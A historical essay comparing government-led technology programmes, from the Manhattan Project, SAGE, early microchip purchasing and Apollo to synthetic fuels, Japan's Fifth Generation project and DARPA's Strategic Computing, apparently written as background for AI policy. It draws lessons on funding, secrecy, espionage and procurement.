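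Groves had White House support, a small supervising committee and very few people to persuade. When scientists in Chicago could not agree on a reactor design, he gave them a week to decide and told them that a wrong decision was better than none. He also told them to pursue more than one design if none stood out, because time mattered more than money.

Private companies built and ran the plants. According to the American Institute of Physics's *Manhattan Project*, Groves wanted DuPont for the plutonium work because the project's leaders doubted that the engineering firm Stone and Webster could manage it. DuPont's managers were reluctant because nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, and they thought the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low. Groves appealed to their patriotism and put three DuPont employees on the committee that reviewed every production method.

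DuPont eventually agreed to work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It also promised to leave the bomb business after the war and offered the government all its patents. The company wanted to protect its reputation, because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Unlike the firms that had refused OSRD's first patent terms, it had no existing business in the field to defend.

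In exchange, DuPont demanded full control of the Oak Ridge plutonium project. The Chicago scientists complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary, and they ended up mainly as consultants to the company. DuPont's engineers favoured a helium-cooled reactor, while the scientists proposed a water-cooled one. DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt compared the two and reluctantly chose the scientists' design. The Army's officers could hardly have settled that argument, so the government depended on independent scientists to challenge its contractor.

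### The bill and what Congress knew

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service. The estimates rose in steps. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official account that Groves commissioned, records that in late 1941 Bush expected the pilot plants to cost four or five million dollars. A year later his request to Roosevelt itemised $500 million.

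The early figures were so poor because the cost of a uranium bomb depended on two unknown quantities:

cost per bomb = kilograms of uranium-235 × cost of separating each kilogram

The MAUD committee underestimated both the amount of uranium-235 a bomb would need and the cost per kilogram. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had expected. Ord estimates that each uranium bomb cost about 70 times the committee's figure of $1.4 million to produce, even without the cost of building the plants. This implies that the committee's cost per kilogram was too low by a factor of about 12 to 14.

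The overrun was tolerable because the war was so expensive. Ord puts the programme's cost up to August 1945 at nine days of American war spending. About two-thirds of the money went on building facilities, and only 8 per cent on all the scientific work. The scientists cost little to employ but were very hard to replace, so a larger budget could not have added many more.

Congress had almost no chance to object. When members asked about the project, the Secretary of War discouraged them from inquiring further or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", although by Groves's account they knew nothing about what it would pay for.

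The Army tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. By early 1946 about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. Szilard later recalled that before the attacks James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, had argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. If that recollection is accurate, the secret spending that had spared the project from scrutiny also gave officials a reason to use the bomb.

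### What remained

OSRD closed after the war, but the Manhattan Project's facilities became permanent. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army at the start of 1947. Los Alamos continued to design weapons, the Chicago laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory, and Oak Ridge also gained a national laboratory. The government owned these laboratories, while universities and companies operated them under contract. This gave the state lasting facilities and close access to experts without making most of them civil servants.

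The laboratories also took on other work. In August 1946 the Oak Ridge reactor supplied the first reactor-made radioactive isotope for medical use. Congress moved the commission's facilities into a new energy research agency in 1974 and then into the Department of Energy in 1977. The government's continuing demand for nuclear weapons helps explain why this capacity survived when much other wartime research capacity dispersed.

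### Was there really a race?

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they believed they were racing Germany. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) argues that they were mistaken. In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. On this view the Manhattan Project deterred nobody, and it mainly brought nuclear weapons into existence earlier, perhaps by a decade.

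Nobody in Washington could have known in 1941 that Germany would not attempt to build a bomb, because Germany had not yet made that decision. Germans had discovered fission, and their war office had started a secret nuclear project in April 1939. Ord writes that German physicists had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany also spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it had the industrial means to attempt a bomb. Its greatest weakness was probably a lack of outstanding scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven abroad. Belfield accepts that the American scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to take part in the Manhattan Project.

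What happened after 1942 is harder to defend. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged a heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied the Germans, yet they did surprisingly little to find out how far the German programme had got. An American mission following the Allied armies established that it was far behind, but not until 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter. By then the project had enormous factories and thousands of people close to finishing a bomb, which could still influence the war with Japan.

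Belfield suggests that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, but this is much less certain than the evidence about Germany. British scientists had already concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union had obtained a summary of their report. Without an American project, Britain or the Soviet Union might have built a bomb in the 1940s or early 1950s, though probably later than the United States did.

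### Secrecy and the Soviet bomb

Many of the project's workers learned what they had been making when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. German and Japanese spies seem to have discovered little. Szilard may have slowed Germany's research by persuading Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite worked well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite incorrectly and dismissed it, so they depended on the vulnerable heavy-water supply from Norway.

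Secrecy also had drawbacks. Like Heisenberg, American physicists worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated in 1942 that it could not, but no outside scientist could check their work. The restrictions also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that an American bomb programme existed because well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals. In 1945 the first edition of the Smyth Report included a sentence about a technical problem in reactors. Officials removed it from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that it was important.

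The most serious leaks came from spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, a month before Roosevelt's go-ahead. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team, worked at Los Alamos and passed on a detailed design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. By a Soviet estimate, the spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in total. Most of them acted from political conviction, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally.

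Soviet physicists made a good start on their own. They had an official nuclear programme from 1939, worked out that a bomb needed fast neutrons, and measured graphite correctly. But the government gave the work low priority after Germany invaded in 1941. When it revived the programme in 1943, it assigned only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

The Soviet physicists had also made the serious mistake of considering only reactors in which the uranium was evenly mixed with graphite or heavy water, which they concluded would need enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned from stolen information that the Americans and British were planning to use natural uranium. Almost immediately they found a better arrangement themselves, with separate lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite. Spies also told them that such a reactor would make plutonium for a bomb. The information was so valuable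 because the physicists were skilled enough to act on a hint.

Espionage could not provide the uranium or the factories. The Soviet programme had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, while a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. By 1945 the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. After Hiroshima proved that a bomb was worth the expense, the Soviet government expanded the effort again.

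The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American advisers had estimated in 1945 that their country was three to ten years ahead in production facilities. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. By that estimate, the first test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying. Belfield thinks espionage mattered more and doubts that the Soviet Union could have caught up so quickly without it.

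Ord concludes that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's should expect its main ideas to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. He argues that this would leave too little time to develop a powerful AI system first and make it safe afterwards, so safety research has to proceed alongside development. He acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully on the bomb project, with the help of an unusually large network of sympathisers. His range also covers only the time ideas take to leak, and a rival may need longer to use them. The Soviet Union had a detailed bomb design in October 1945 but needed almost four more years to produce a working weapon.

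China was in a much weaker position when its leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955. It was poor and had few nuclear physicists. The Soviet Union provided training and equipment, then withdrew its advisers in 1960, during a devastating famine. China moved many of its best scientists and engineers into the weapons programme, and in 1962 it set up a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could direct ministries to support them. It tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a far more powerful fusion bomb in 1967. The same step took the United States seven years and France eight. China had the advantage of knowing that both weapons were possible, but its programme took scarce experts away from civilian work that the country badly needed.

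## 1950–1986: the government as customer for chips, spacecraft and energy

After the Soviet bomb test of August 1949, American cities faced possible nuclear attack from the air. The Air Force decided to defend them with a network of computers. It had to pay others to invent the computers, and then buy them in quantity. The government later bought early microchips and the Apollo spacecraft in much the same way. In the 1980s it tried to create a synthetic fuel industry, but expected private customers to buy most of the fuel.

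### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, combined reports from radars on land, at sea and in the air, showed approaching aircraft on screens and helped officers direct fighters and missiles against them. It needed a computer that could respond to events as they happened. The closest candidate was Whirlwind, which the Navy had been funding at MIT since 1944, originally as part of a flight simulator. The engineer Jay Forrester had turned it into a general-purpose digital computer, and its estimated cost had risen from $875,000 to almost $3 million. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Navy planned to cut Whirlwind's annual budget by more than three-quarters in 1951. George Valley, an MIT physicist who led the Air Force's committee on air defence, saved the project by persuading the Air Force to pay for it.

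MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to design the SAGE system. It gave researchers the same freedom as the wartime Radiation Laboratory had. Norman Taylor, one of SAGE's designers, recalled that the team used a pool of research money to build a large new computer memory without asking the steering committee. IBM developed and made the computers, Burroughs handled communications between sites, and Western Electric put up the buildings. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that had begun as an Air Force project, took on most of the software.

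The first SAGE centre opened in 1958 and the Air Force completed the network in 1963. The National Research Council counts 23 centres and puts the cost at $8 billion to $12 billion, while IBM, in its own history, counts 27 and puts the cost at about $8 billion. Even the lower estimate is more than three times what the Manhattan Project cost, before allowing for inflation.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American planners began to worry more about long-range missiles than about the bombers SAGE was meant to stop. The Air Force finished the network anyway and kept it running until 1984. SAGE still had some use because the Soviet Union still had bombers, but it was a very expensive defence against what had become the smaller threat.

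SAGE's effect on the computer industry was much greater. Hardly anyone in the early 1950s knew how to write a very large program, so RAND had to train people. Its SAGE division outgrew the rest of the organisation and in 1956 became a separate non-profit company, the System Development Corporation. By 1963 the company had trained more than 10,000 people in computer systems, and 6,000 of them had left for other employers. It chose not to match outside salary offers, partly because Air Force pay scales limited what it could pay. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, describes the project as a "university" of sorts for programmers. The training helped the country's software industry, but the Air Force's contractor kept losing skilled staff.

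IBM's SAGE staff grew from about 300 at the end of 1953 to more than 7,000 by 1958. By the company's account, the project brought in 80 per cent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, puts the share at over half for the 1950s as a whole, but that includes other Air Force work. IBM used the experience to build the SABRE airline reservation system with American Airlines. SAGE and Whirlwind also introduced magnetic-core memory, which stored data in tiny magnetised rings and remained the standard until the early 1970s. But IBM was already a large maker of office equipment, and Mowery attributes its later dominance partly to the sales and manufacturing skills it had built up there.

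Much smaller government orders also influenced what companies built. IBM developed its 701 computer partly because the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had each agreed to buy at least one. When IBM was deciding whether to fully develop the 650, it forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the federal government. It eventually sold 1,800.

For a few years the government also had its own central team of computer experts, at the National Bureau of Standards. The bureau chose suppliers for other agencies and supervised the suppliers' work. When one supplier fell behind, the bureau built its own machine, which in 1950 became the country's first working electronic computer to store its programs in memory. Staff from other agencies learned to program on it. In the mid-1950s the bureau lost much of its research funding amid political disputes, including one over additives for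 car batteries, and its computing work never recovered.

### The first buyers of microchips

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first in 1958, and a year later Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce them.

The armed services had been paying for smaller electronics throughout the 1950s, but they had backed other designs. Slomovic (1988) recounts in *Anteing Up* that the Army spent $26 million on small stackable modules, the Navy funded thin-film circuits, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics. Kilby's invention did not fit any of these programmes, and he developed it without government money. But Texas Instruments knew that the military badly wanted smaller and more reliable components. The prospect of large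 orders, which Mowery compares to a prize, led the company to risk its own funds.

Most private buyers were sceptical. The Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided not to use chips in its new System/360 computers. But the chips' low weight and power consumption could justify the price in a missile or spacecraft. A demonstration computer that Texas Instruments built for the Air Force in 1961 used 587 chips to do the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts.

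Two decisions in 1962 brought chips into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile. That autumn Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom Minuteman circuits. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of chips.

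| Year | Chips shipped to the federal government ($ million) | Chips shipped to other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

These figures come from Slomovic, and the split between buyers is an estimate for the first three years. Mowery also reproduces a different series, which puts the government's share in 1965 at only 55 per cent. In both series, government purchases kept rising, but the government's share fell quickly because private demand grew faster.

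Prices fell steeply over the same period. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reports that many early components cost over $100, but by 1965 an industrial buyer could get a simple circuit for a dollar. The products differ, so these prices give only a rough idea of the fall.

Much of the reduction came from learning. A manufacturer makes many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and at first most of them are faulty. As engineers find the causes, they get more working chips from the same materials and labour. In Slomovic's typical figures for a later period, about 9 per cent of chips passed every stage when a product was new and 26 per cent when it was mature, so each wafer yielded almost three times as many chips to sell.

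Costs for early semiconductors fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time total output since the start of production doubled. If *r* is the reduction per doubling and *n* is the number of doublings, then:

unit cost = initial unit cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

If the cost of a chip falls by 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, a chip that initially costs $100 to make would cost about $11 after ten doublings. At 30 per cent, it would cost about $3. Ten doublings mean roughly a thousand times as much output, but the early ones need few sales, because going from 1,000 chips to 2,000 takes only another 1,000, while going from one million to two million takes another million. An early customer can therefore have a lot of influence for little money. Between 1962 and 1964, when the government was almost the only buyer, it bought $54 million of chips, less than 0.3 per cent of what Apollo eventually cost.

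A company that expects these savings could sell at a loss until they arrive, but it would risk finding too few customers. Government orders removed much of that risk. The military paid roughly twice the private price for semiconductors in the 1950s, and its agencies paid suppliers while work was in progress and told them how the devices performed.

The military also required that a second company be able to make each chip, so that one supplier's problems would not delay a missile. Companies therefore had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge with competitors. New firms benefited more from purchases than from research funding. In 1959 they received 22 per cent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 per cent of all semiconductor sales. *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises* (Ran, 2007) quotes an estimate that they made 69 per cent of sales to the military.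 A 1956 antitrust settlement also helped them by leading AT&T, which had invented the transistor, to license its patents at nominal rates.

Computer makers would probably have adopted chips eventually without Apollo or Minuteman, since Texas Instruments saw their commercial potential from the beginning. Government orders most likely created a mass market sooner, though nobody can say by how many years.

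The government's influence on the chip industry did not last. Federal purchases fell from 48 per cent of all semiconductor shipments in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1977, and commercial manufacturers lost interest in small military orders with demanding specifications. Around 1980 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. It planned to spend about $200 million over six years, but the work took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Slomovic reported in 1988 that contractors had met the first phase's technical targets, but that only one aircraft was receiving the new chips. Weapons managers did not want to risk untried parts that cost more than older ones. Mowery much later judged that the programme had failed to meet its objectives. Intel had refused to take part, and by 1988 it was preparing a commercial chip with over a million transistors.

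### Apollo

Congress funded Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space. NASA officially had five goals for the programme, including scientific exploration and American leadership in space, but the main one was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home safely. Everyone involved could tell whether a proposed design would help achieve it.

NASA used its own engineers to set requirements and supervise the work, while contractors did most of the design and construction. The agency needed both to develop the Apollo guidance computer. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed the computer and built a prototype with Fairchild's chips in 1962. NASA then needed engineers who could judge whether the chips, which had been on sale for about a year, were reliable enough for crewed flight.

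Apollo cost $19.4 billion at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. About a third of that, $6.4 billion, went to the Saturn V rockets. The spacecraft cost another $5.9 billion, including $2.2 billion for the modules that landed on the Moon, and flight operations cost $1.6 billion. Spending peaked in fiscal year 1966, three years before the first landing, because developing and building the equipment cost far more than flying it. Apollo received $3 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion budget that year.

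*Large Nondefense R&D Projects in the Budget* (Moore and Webre, 1991), a Congressional Budget Office paper, describes federal spending on civilian research as following a "roller-coaster pattern". Spending rose with Apollo in the 1960s and fell as the programme wound down, until health research, the space shuttle and energy programmes pushed it back up. The chip industry grew even as the government's share of its sales fell, because private customers took over. Moon landings had no other customer, so they stopped when the government stopped paying for them, and the last was in December 1972.

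### ARPA

Sputnik also led the US government to create the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958. Its task was to protect the Defense Department from technological surprises by funding risky, long-term research. It reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, which kept it out of the rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force. ARPA was not a mobilisation programme, because it had no end date and no single product to deliver.

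The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began as the US Department of Defense's space agency but soon lost that role to NASA and turned to other problems, such as missile defence and detecting nuclear tests. It relied on a small staff, scientists on temporary assignment from universities and companies, and the department's existing laboratories and contract offices, rather than building its own laboratories. In 1961 a new director, Jack Ruina, gave office heads and programme managers much more independence and put scientific quality ahead of immediate military use.

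Managers could act quickly because ARPA made good use of existing rules. Its money did not expire at the end of the budget year, and it could fund projects several years ahead, accept unsolicited proposals and award contracts without competition. When the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider arrived in 1962 to work on military command systems, he set up an office for basic computing research and ran it largely without direction from Ruina, who was busy with missile defence. Licklider wanted computers to help people think as well as calculate. He chose his own successor, and the office pursued this aim for years, including when it later funded artificial intelligence.

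This freedom meant that a programme manager with poor judgement could waste money for years before anyone noticed. ARPA limited the damage by keeping its staff small and temporary, but its success depended heavily on whom it hired.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian Revolution of 1979 sharply raised oil prices. The government responded to the first crisis by spending much more on energy research. After the second, President Carter proposed an $88 billion corporation to reduce US dependence on foreign oil, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to help companies make oil and gas from coal, oil shale and other domestic sources. Its targets were the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Just under $20 billion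 was available immediately, with the rest to follow.

The corporation was supposed to build its own plants only as a last resort. Resources' *Whither Synfuels* lists the corporation's other tools in order of preference: price guarantees, purchase agreements, loan guarantees, direct loans and joint ventures. Under a price guarantee, a company that needed $60 a barrel would receive $20 from the government if the market price was only $40. The government therefore took on the risk of low oil prices but left the company with the risk that its plant would not work.

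Congress's 1987 target was ambitious because meeting it would have taken ten plants producing 50,000 barrels a day each, and nobody had ever built one. Hans Landsberg of the research institute Resources for the Future estimated in *The Death of Synfuels*, published in *Resources*, that each plant would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, use 7 million tons of coal a year and perhaps employ 4,000 people.

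By the start of 1983 companies were building only two major plants, and both had received government help before the corporation existed. Resources' *Synfuels* gives their planned output as 22,000 and 10,000 barrels a day, together about 6 per cent of the 1987 target. When Landsberg wrote in early 1986, the main projects stood as follows:

| Project | Government support | Position in early 1986 |
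|---|---|---|
| Cool Water, California: gas from coal, for electricity | $120 million price guarantee | Working well since 1984 |
| Unocal, Colorado: oil from shale | $400 million price guarantee | Stopped by technical problems |
| Dow, Louisiana: gas from coal | $620 million price guarantee | Under construction |
| Great Plains, North Dakota: gas from coal | $1.5 billion loan guarantee | Producing, but abandoned by its owners |

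The Department of Energy had agreed the support for Unocal and Great Plains, so the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had itself arranged support only for Cool Water and Dow. In 1984 Congress cut the money the corporation could commit by nearly half. President Reagan signed a law abolishing it in December 1985, and it closed in April 1986.

### Four criteria for comparing the programmes

In 2009, the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and federal energy research by their funding, the perceived threat behind them, the clarity of their goals and the customer for the technology.

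| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion over 5 years | $98 billion over 14 years | $118 billion over 35 years |
| Average per year (2008 dollars) | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion ($7 billion in 1975–80) |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
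| Perceived threat | A German atomic bomb | Soviet dominance in space | Expensive and insecure oil, later climate change |
| Goal | Build a bomb | Land people on the Moon and return them | Diverse energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection |
| Customer | Government | Government | Mainly private buyers |

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), a benchmark that some people now apply to AI. Energy research peaked at 0.1 per cent.

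Carter had called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but the Congressional Research Service points out that the danger was mostly economic. The goals of energy research could also conflict, since a new fuel that reduced oil imports might be too expensive or too dirty to use.

The comparison cannot show which of the four criteria mattered most. The two successes had more money relative to the economy, a more urgent threat, a clearer goal and a guaranteed customer, and any of these might explain the difference. SAGE also had an obvious threat, a clear task and a government customer, but the Air Force still got a system designed for the wrong danger. A clear goal and a committed customer make a programme more likely to finish, but they do not ensure that the result will still be worth having.

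### Cheap oil or bad management?

The Congressional Research Service attributes the corporation's closure to lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Landsberg also saw several causes, but gave more weight to how Congress had designed the corporation. He thought Congress had demanded large-scale production when the main aim should have been to learn which methods worked, and that the huge budget reinforced this mistake. He also thought the managers behaved like investment bankers, checking whether applicants were creditworthy when they should have been managing innovation.

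Falling oil prices clearly caused much of the damage. Prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies lowered their forecasts and withdrew from one project after another. Great Plains could make gas on a commercial scale, but its owners abandoned it in 1985 when the Department of Energy refused to renegotiate their support. They would probably have kept it running if oil had stayed expensive.

Even high oil prices would not have fixed Unocal's shale plant or made the 1987 target realistic. Companies could hardly have found sites for ten enormous plants, built them and got them all working within seven years of the law passing. The private customers disappeared because oil became cheap, but poor design and management help to explain why the corporation had achieved so little by then.

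Mowery contrasts the chip industry with federal energy programmes, which had unstable research funding and little systematic support for early demand. The corporation's guarantees were an attempt to provide that support, but synthetic fuel was much less suited than chips to learning by repetition. A chip company could make thousands of devices, find out what was wrong and quickly try again. Each full-sized fuel plant would have cost billions of dollars and taken years to build, so even a few doublings of output would have been extremely expensive. Smaller plants such as Cool Water were a more sensible way to start.

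Landsberg also described the programme as a form of national insurance. On that view, the fall in oil prices did not prove the policy was a mistake, just as a year without a fire does not prove that a homeowner was wrong to buy fire insurance. The programme also cost much less than the headline figure of $88 billion, because price guarantees cost nothing unless a plant produced fuel. Taxpayers faced the largest loss at Great Plains, where the government had guaranteed a loan.

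Landsberg thought abolishing the corporation could prove unwise, because oil would eventually become expensive again and the country had learned something from its mistakes. Congress cancelled the remaining money but gave the Department of Energy $400 million for a three-year programme on cleaner ways to burn coal. The department also inherited the Great Plains plant, and in January 1986 it was running the plant while looking for a buyer.

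## 1982–1996: national computing and AI programmes in Japan, the United States and Britain

In 1982 Japan started a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain started their own programmes within two years. These were the first large state programmes aimed at AI, and all three were based on the belief that whoever led in AI would lead the computer industry. In 1987 American chip makers and the US government started a fourth programme, SEMATECH, with a much narrower aim.

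### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japanese computer makers had long followed American and British designs. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which had helped build the country's steel and electronics industries, wanted the computer makers to lead. After three years of study, it launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. "Fifth generation" meant a successor to computers based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors.

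The ministry and companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. In *Aim of the Project*, ICOT described drawing logical conclusions from stored knowledge as the central task of future computing, and it chose logic programming as the core language for this. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove the answer from them. For example, the computer can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent from the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent.

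A computer can often explore several branches of the search for a proof at once, so ICOT also chose parallel machines, in which many processors work together. The choice looked sound to experts. While the project was under way, Robert Kowalski argued in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* that logic programming could take advantage of parallel hardware and had much to offer databases and software design as well as AI.

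ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. A typical workstation of the early 1980s performed about 100,000 per second. The target was a prototype that could perform between 100 million and one billion.

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Manufacturers did much of the building under contract. In 1991, the most expensive year, ICOT had 90 staff and its contractors had about 500 people on the project. Most of ICOT's researchers came from companies and returned to them after about three years, so the institute kept losing experienced people but also steadily supplied them to industry.

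By 1992 ICOT and its contractors had built five types of parallel machine, an operating system and a programming language called KL1. They had also written programs for legal reasoning, proving theorems and analysing biological data. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, one foreign evaluator put the hardware's speed at 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range and about a thousand times the speed of the early workstations.

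Hardly anyone wanted to buy the machines. General-purpose computers from companies such as Sun Microsystems, and processors from Intel, had improved much faster than the planners expected. They also had many other uses, so their makers could spread the cost of each new design over a large market. Commercial workstations soon outperformed the ones ICOT had developed along the way, too.

The software was also a disappointment. The project had chosen logic programming as a natural link between AI and parallel hardware. An ordinary logic program can try one rule, find that it leads nowhere, and go back to try another, but this is awkward when many processors are working at once. ICOT's researchers therefore adopted languages in which the computer commits to one rule and discards the alternatives. This made parallel programs easier to run, but they could now miss answers that followed logically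 from their own facts.

Accounts differ on how rigid the project was. According to ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, it had three stages, and managers planned each in detail only at the end of the previous one, with a budget that depended on results. But another evaluator, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought ICOT had forced basic research into a framework designed for industrial development, with phases, milestones and hardware set too far in advance. Both accounts can be true, because managers could change the details at each stage, and did change the programming language, but never reconsidered whether logic programming and special-purpose machines were the right foundation.

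### Strategic Computing: one plan for chips, computers and AI

The American reply came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the renamed Pentagon agency founded after Sputnik. Its Strategic Computing Initiative cost just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its funding before they had finished. They never obtained full access to its records and had to rely partly on papers from former employees' attics and basements. Their book is more critical than most official histories.

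Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed the programme in September 1982. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were ready for large advances, and that American universities had good researchers who had been short of money since the mid-1970s. To justify the cost, he pointed to Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology.

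DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the idea but knew that Congress would want to hear what the military would get. Kahn objected that nobody could name the products of basic research in advance, and compared it to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Cooper insisted on naming specific applications, and Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits his willingness to do so with winning over Washington.

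The plan that DARPA published in October 1983 included both Kahn's pyramid of technologies and Cooper's timeline. In the pyramid, better chips would make new parallel computers possible, these would run more capable AI software, and the software would support military applications at the top. The timeline set dates by which three demonstrations had to reach set levels of performance. The plan did not cover what would happen if a demonstration was due before the layers beneath it were ready.

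### The three demonstrations

The first demonstration was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot that had to find its own way along roads and eventually across country. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions per second, when computers in 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The parallel computers lower in the pyramid were supposed to close that gap.

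DARPA chose the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build its autonomous vehicle in August 1984. Most of the researchers who were to supply advanced vision software did not get their contracts until 1985, and three waited until 1986. But DARPA had brought the first public demonstration forward to May 1985, so Martin's engineers bought standard parts and wrote software for that one test. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace but, according to DARPA, 100 times faster than any earlier one.

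Shadows, reflections, new asphalt and mud on the road caused errors in the vehicle's vision system. Programs that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and those that worked on hills failed on bends. The engineers still made progress. In 1987 the vehicle reached 20 kilometres an hour on a road and chose its own route across open country. But the engineers were so busy preparing for demonstrations that university researchers could rarely test new ideas on it. The Army had never asked for such a vehicle and showed little interest. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, after spending over $13 million on the first phase.

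The Pilot's Associate was meant to help a fighter pilot plan a mission, assess threats and watch for faults in the aircraft. It consisted of five cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Lockheed and McDonnell led rival teams and paid half the cost themselves, hoping the experience would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. They produced some useful components, but DARPA cancelled the project before the assistant was complete.

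Battle Management, which helped naval commanders plan operations, was the most successful. DARPA installed a test system next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data as the real headquarters and let naval officers say what needed fixing. By 1987 its program for tracking ship readiness could do in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

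The Navy's involvement clearly helped, but Battle Management was also an easier problem. The system worked with reports already in a form a computer could process, whereas the vehicle had to interpret camera images of whatever was around it. A committed customer was not enough for success, since the Pilot's Associate had strong support from the Air Force and still did not reach its goal.

### Why the layers did not connect

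Roland and Shiman see the failure to connect the programme's parts as its central problem. The simplest cause was that DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research they depended on, or even earlier, so the applications had to use what was already available. Even where new software existed, it was hard to transfer. University researchers used the Unix operating system, which Martin's first computers did not run, and Martin's engineers did not have time to adapt the programs.

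Some layers also advanced much faster than others. Speech recognition and programs that interpreted written English beat their targets, while vision fell furthest short. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose expert system that users could fill with knowledge of any subject, but the companies working on it never produced one that did everything required. Faster computers could not make up for this, because researchers did not know what programs to run on them.

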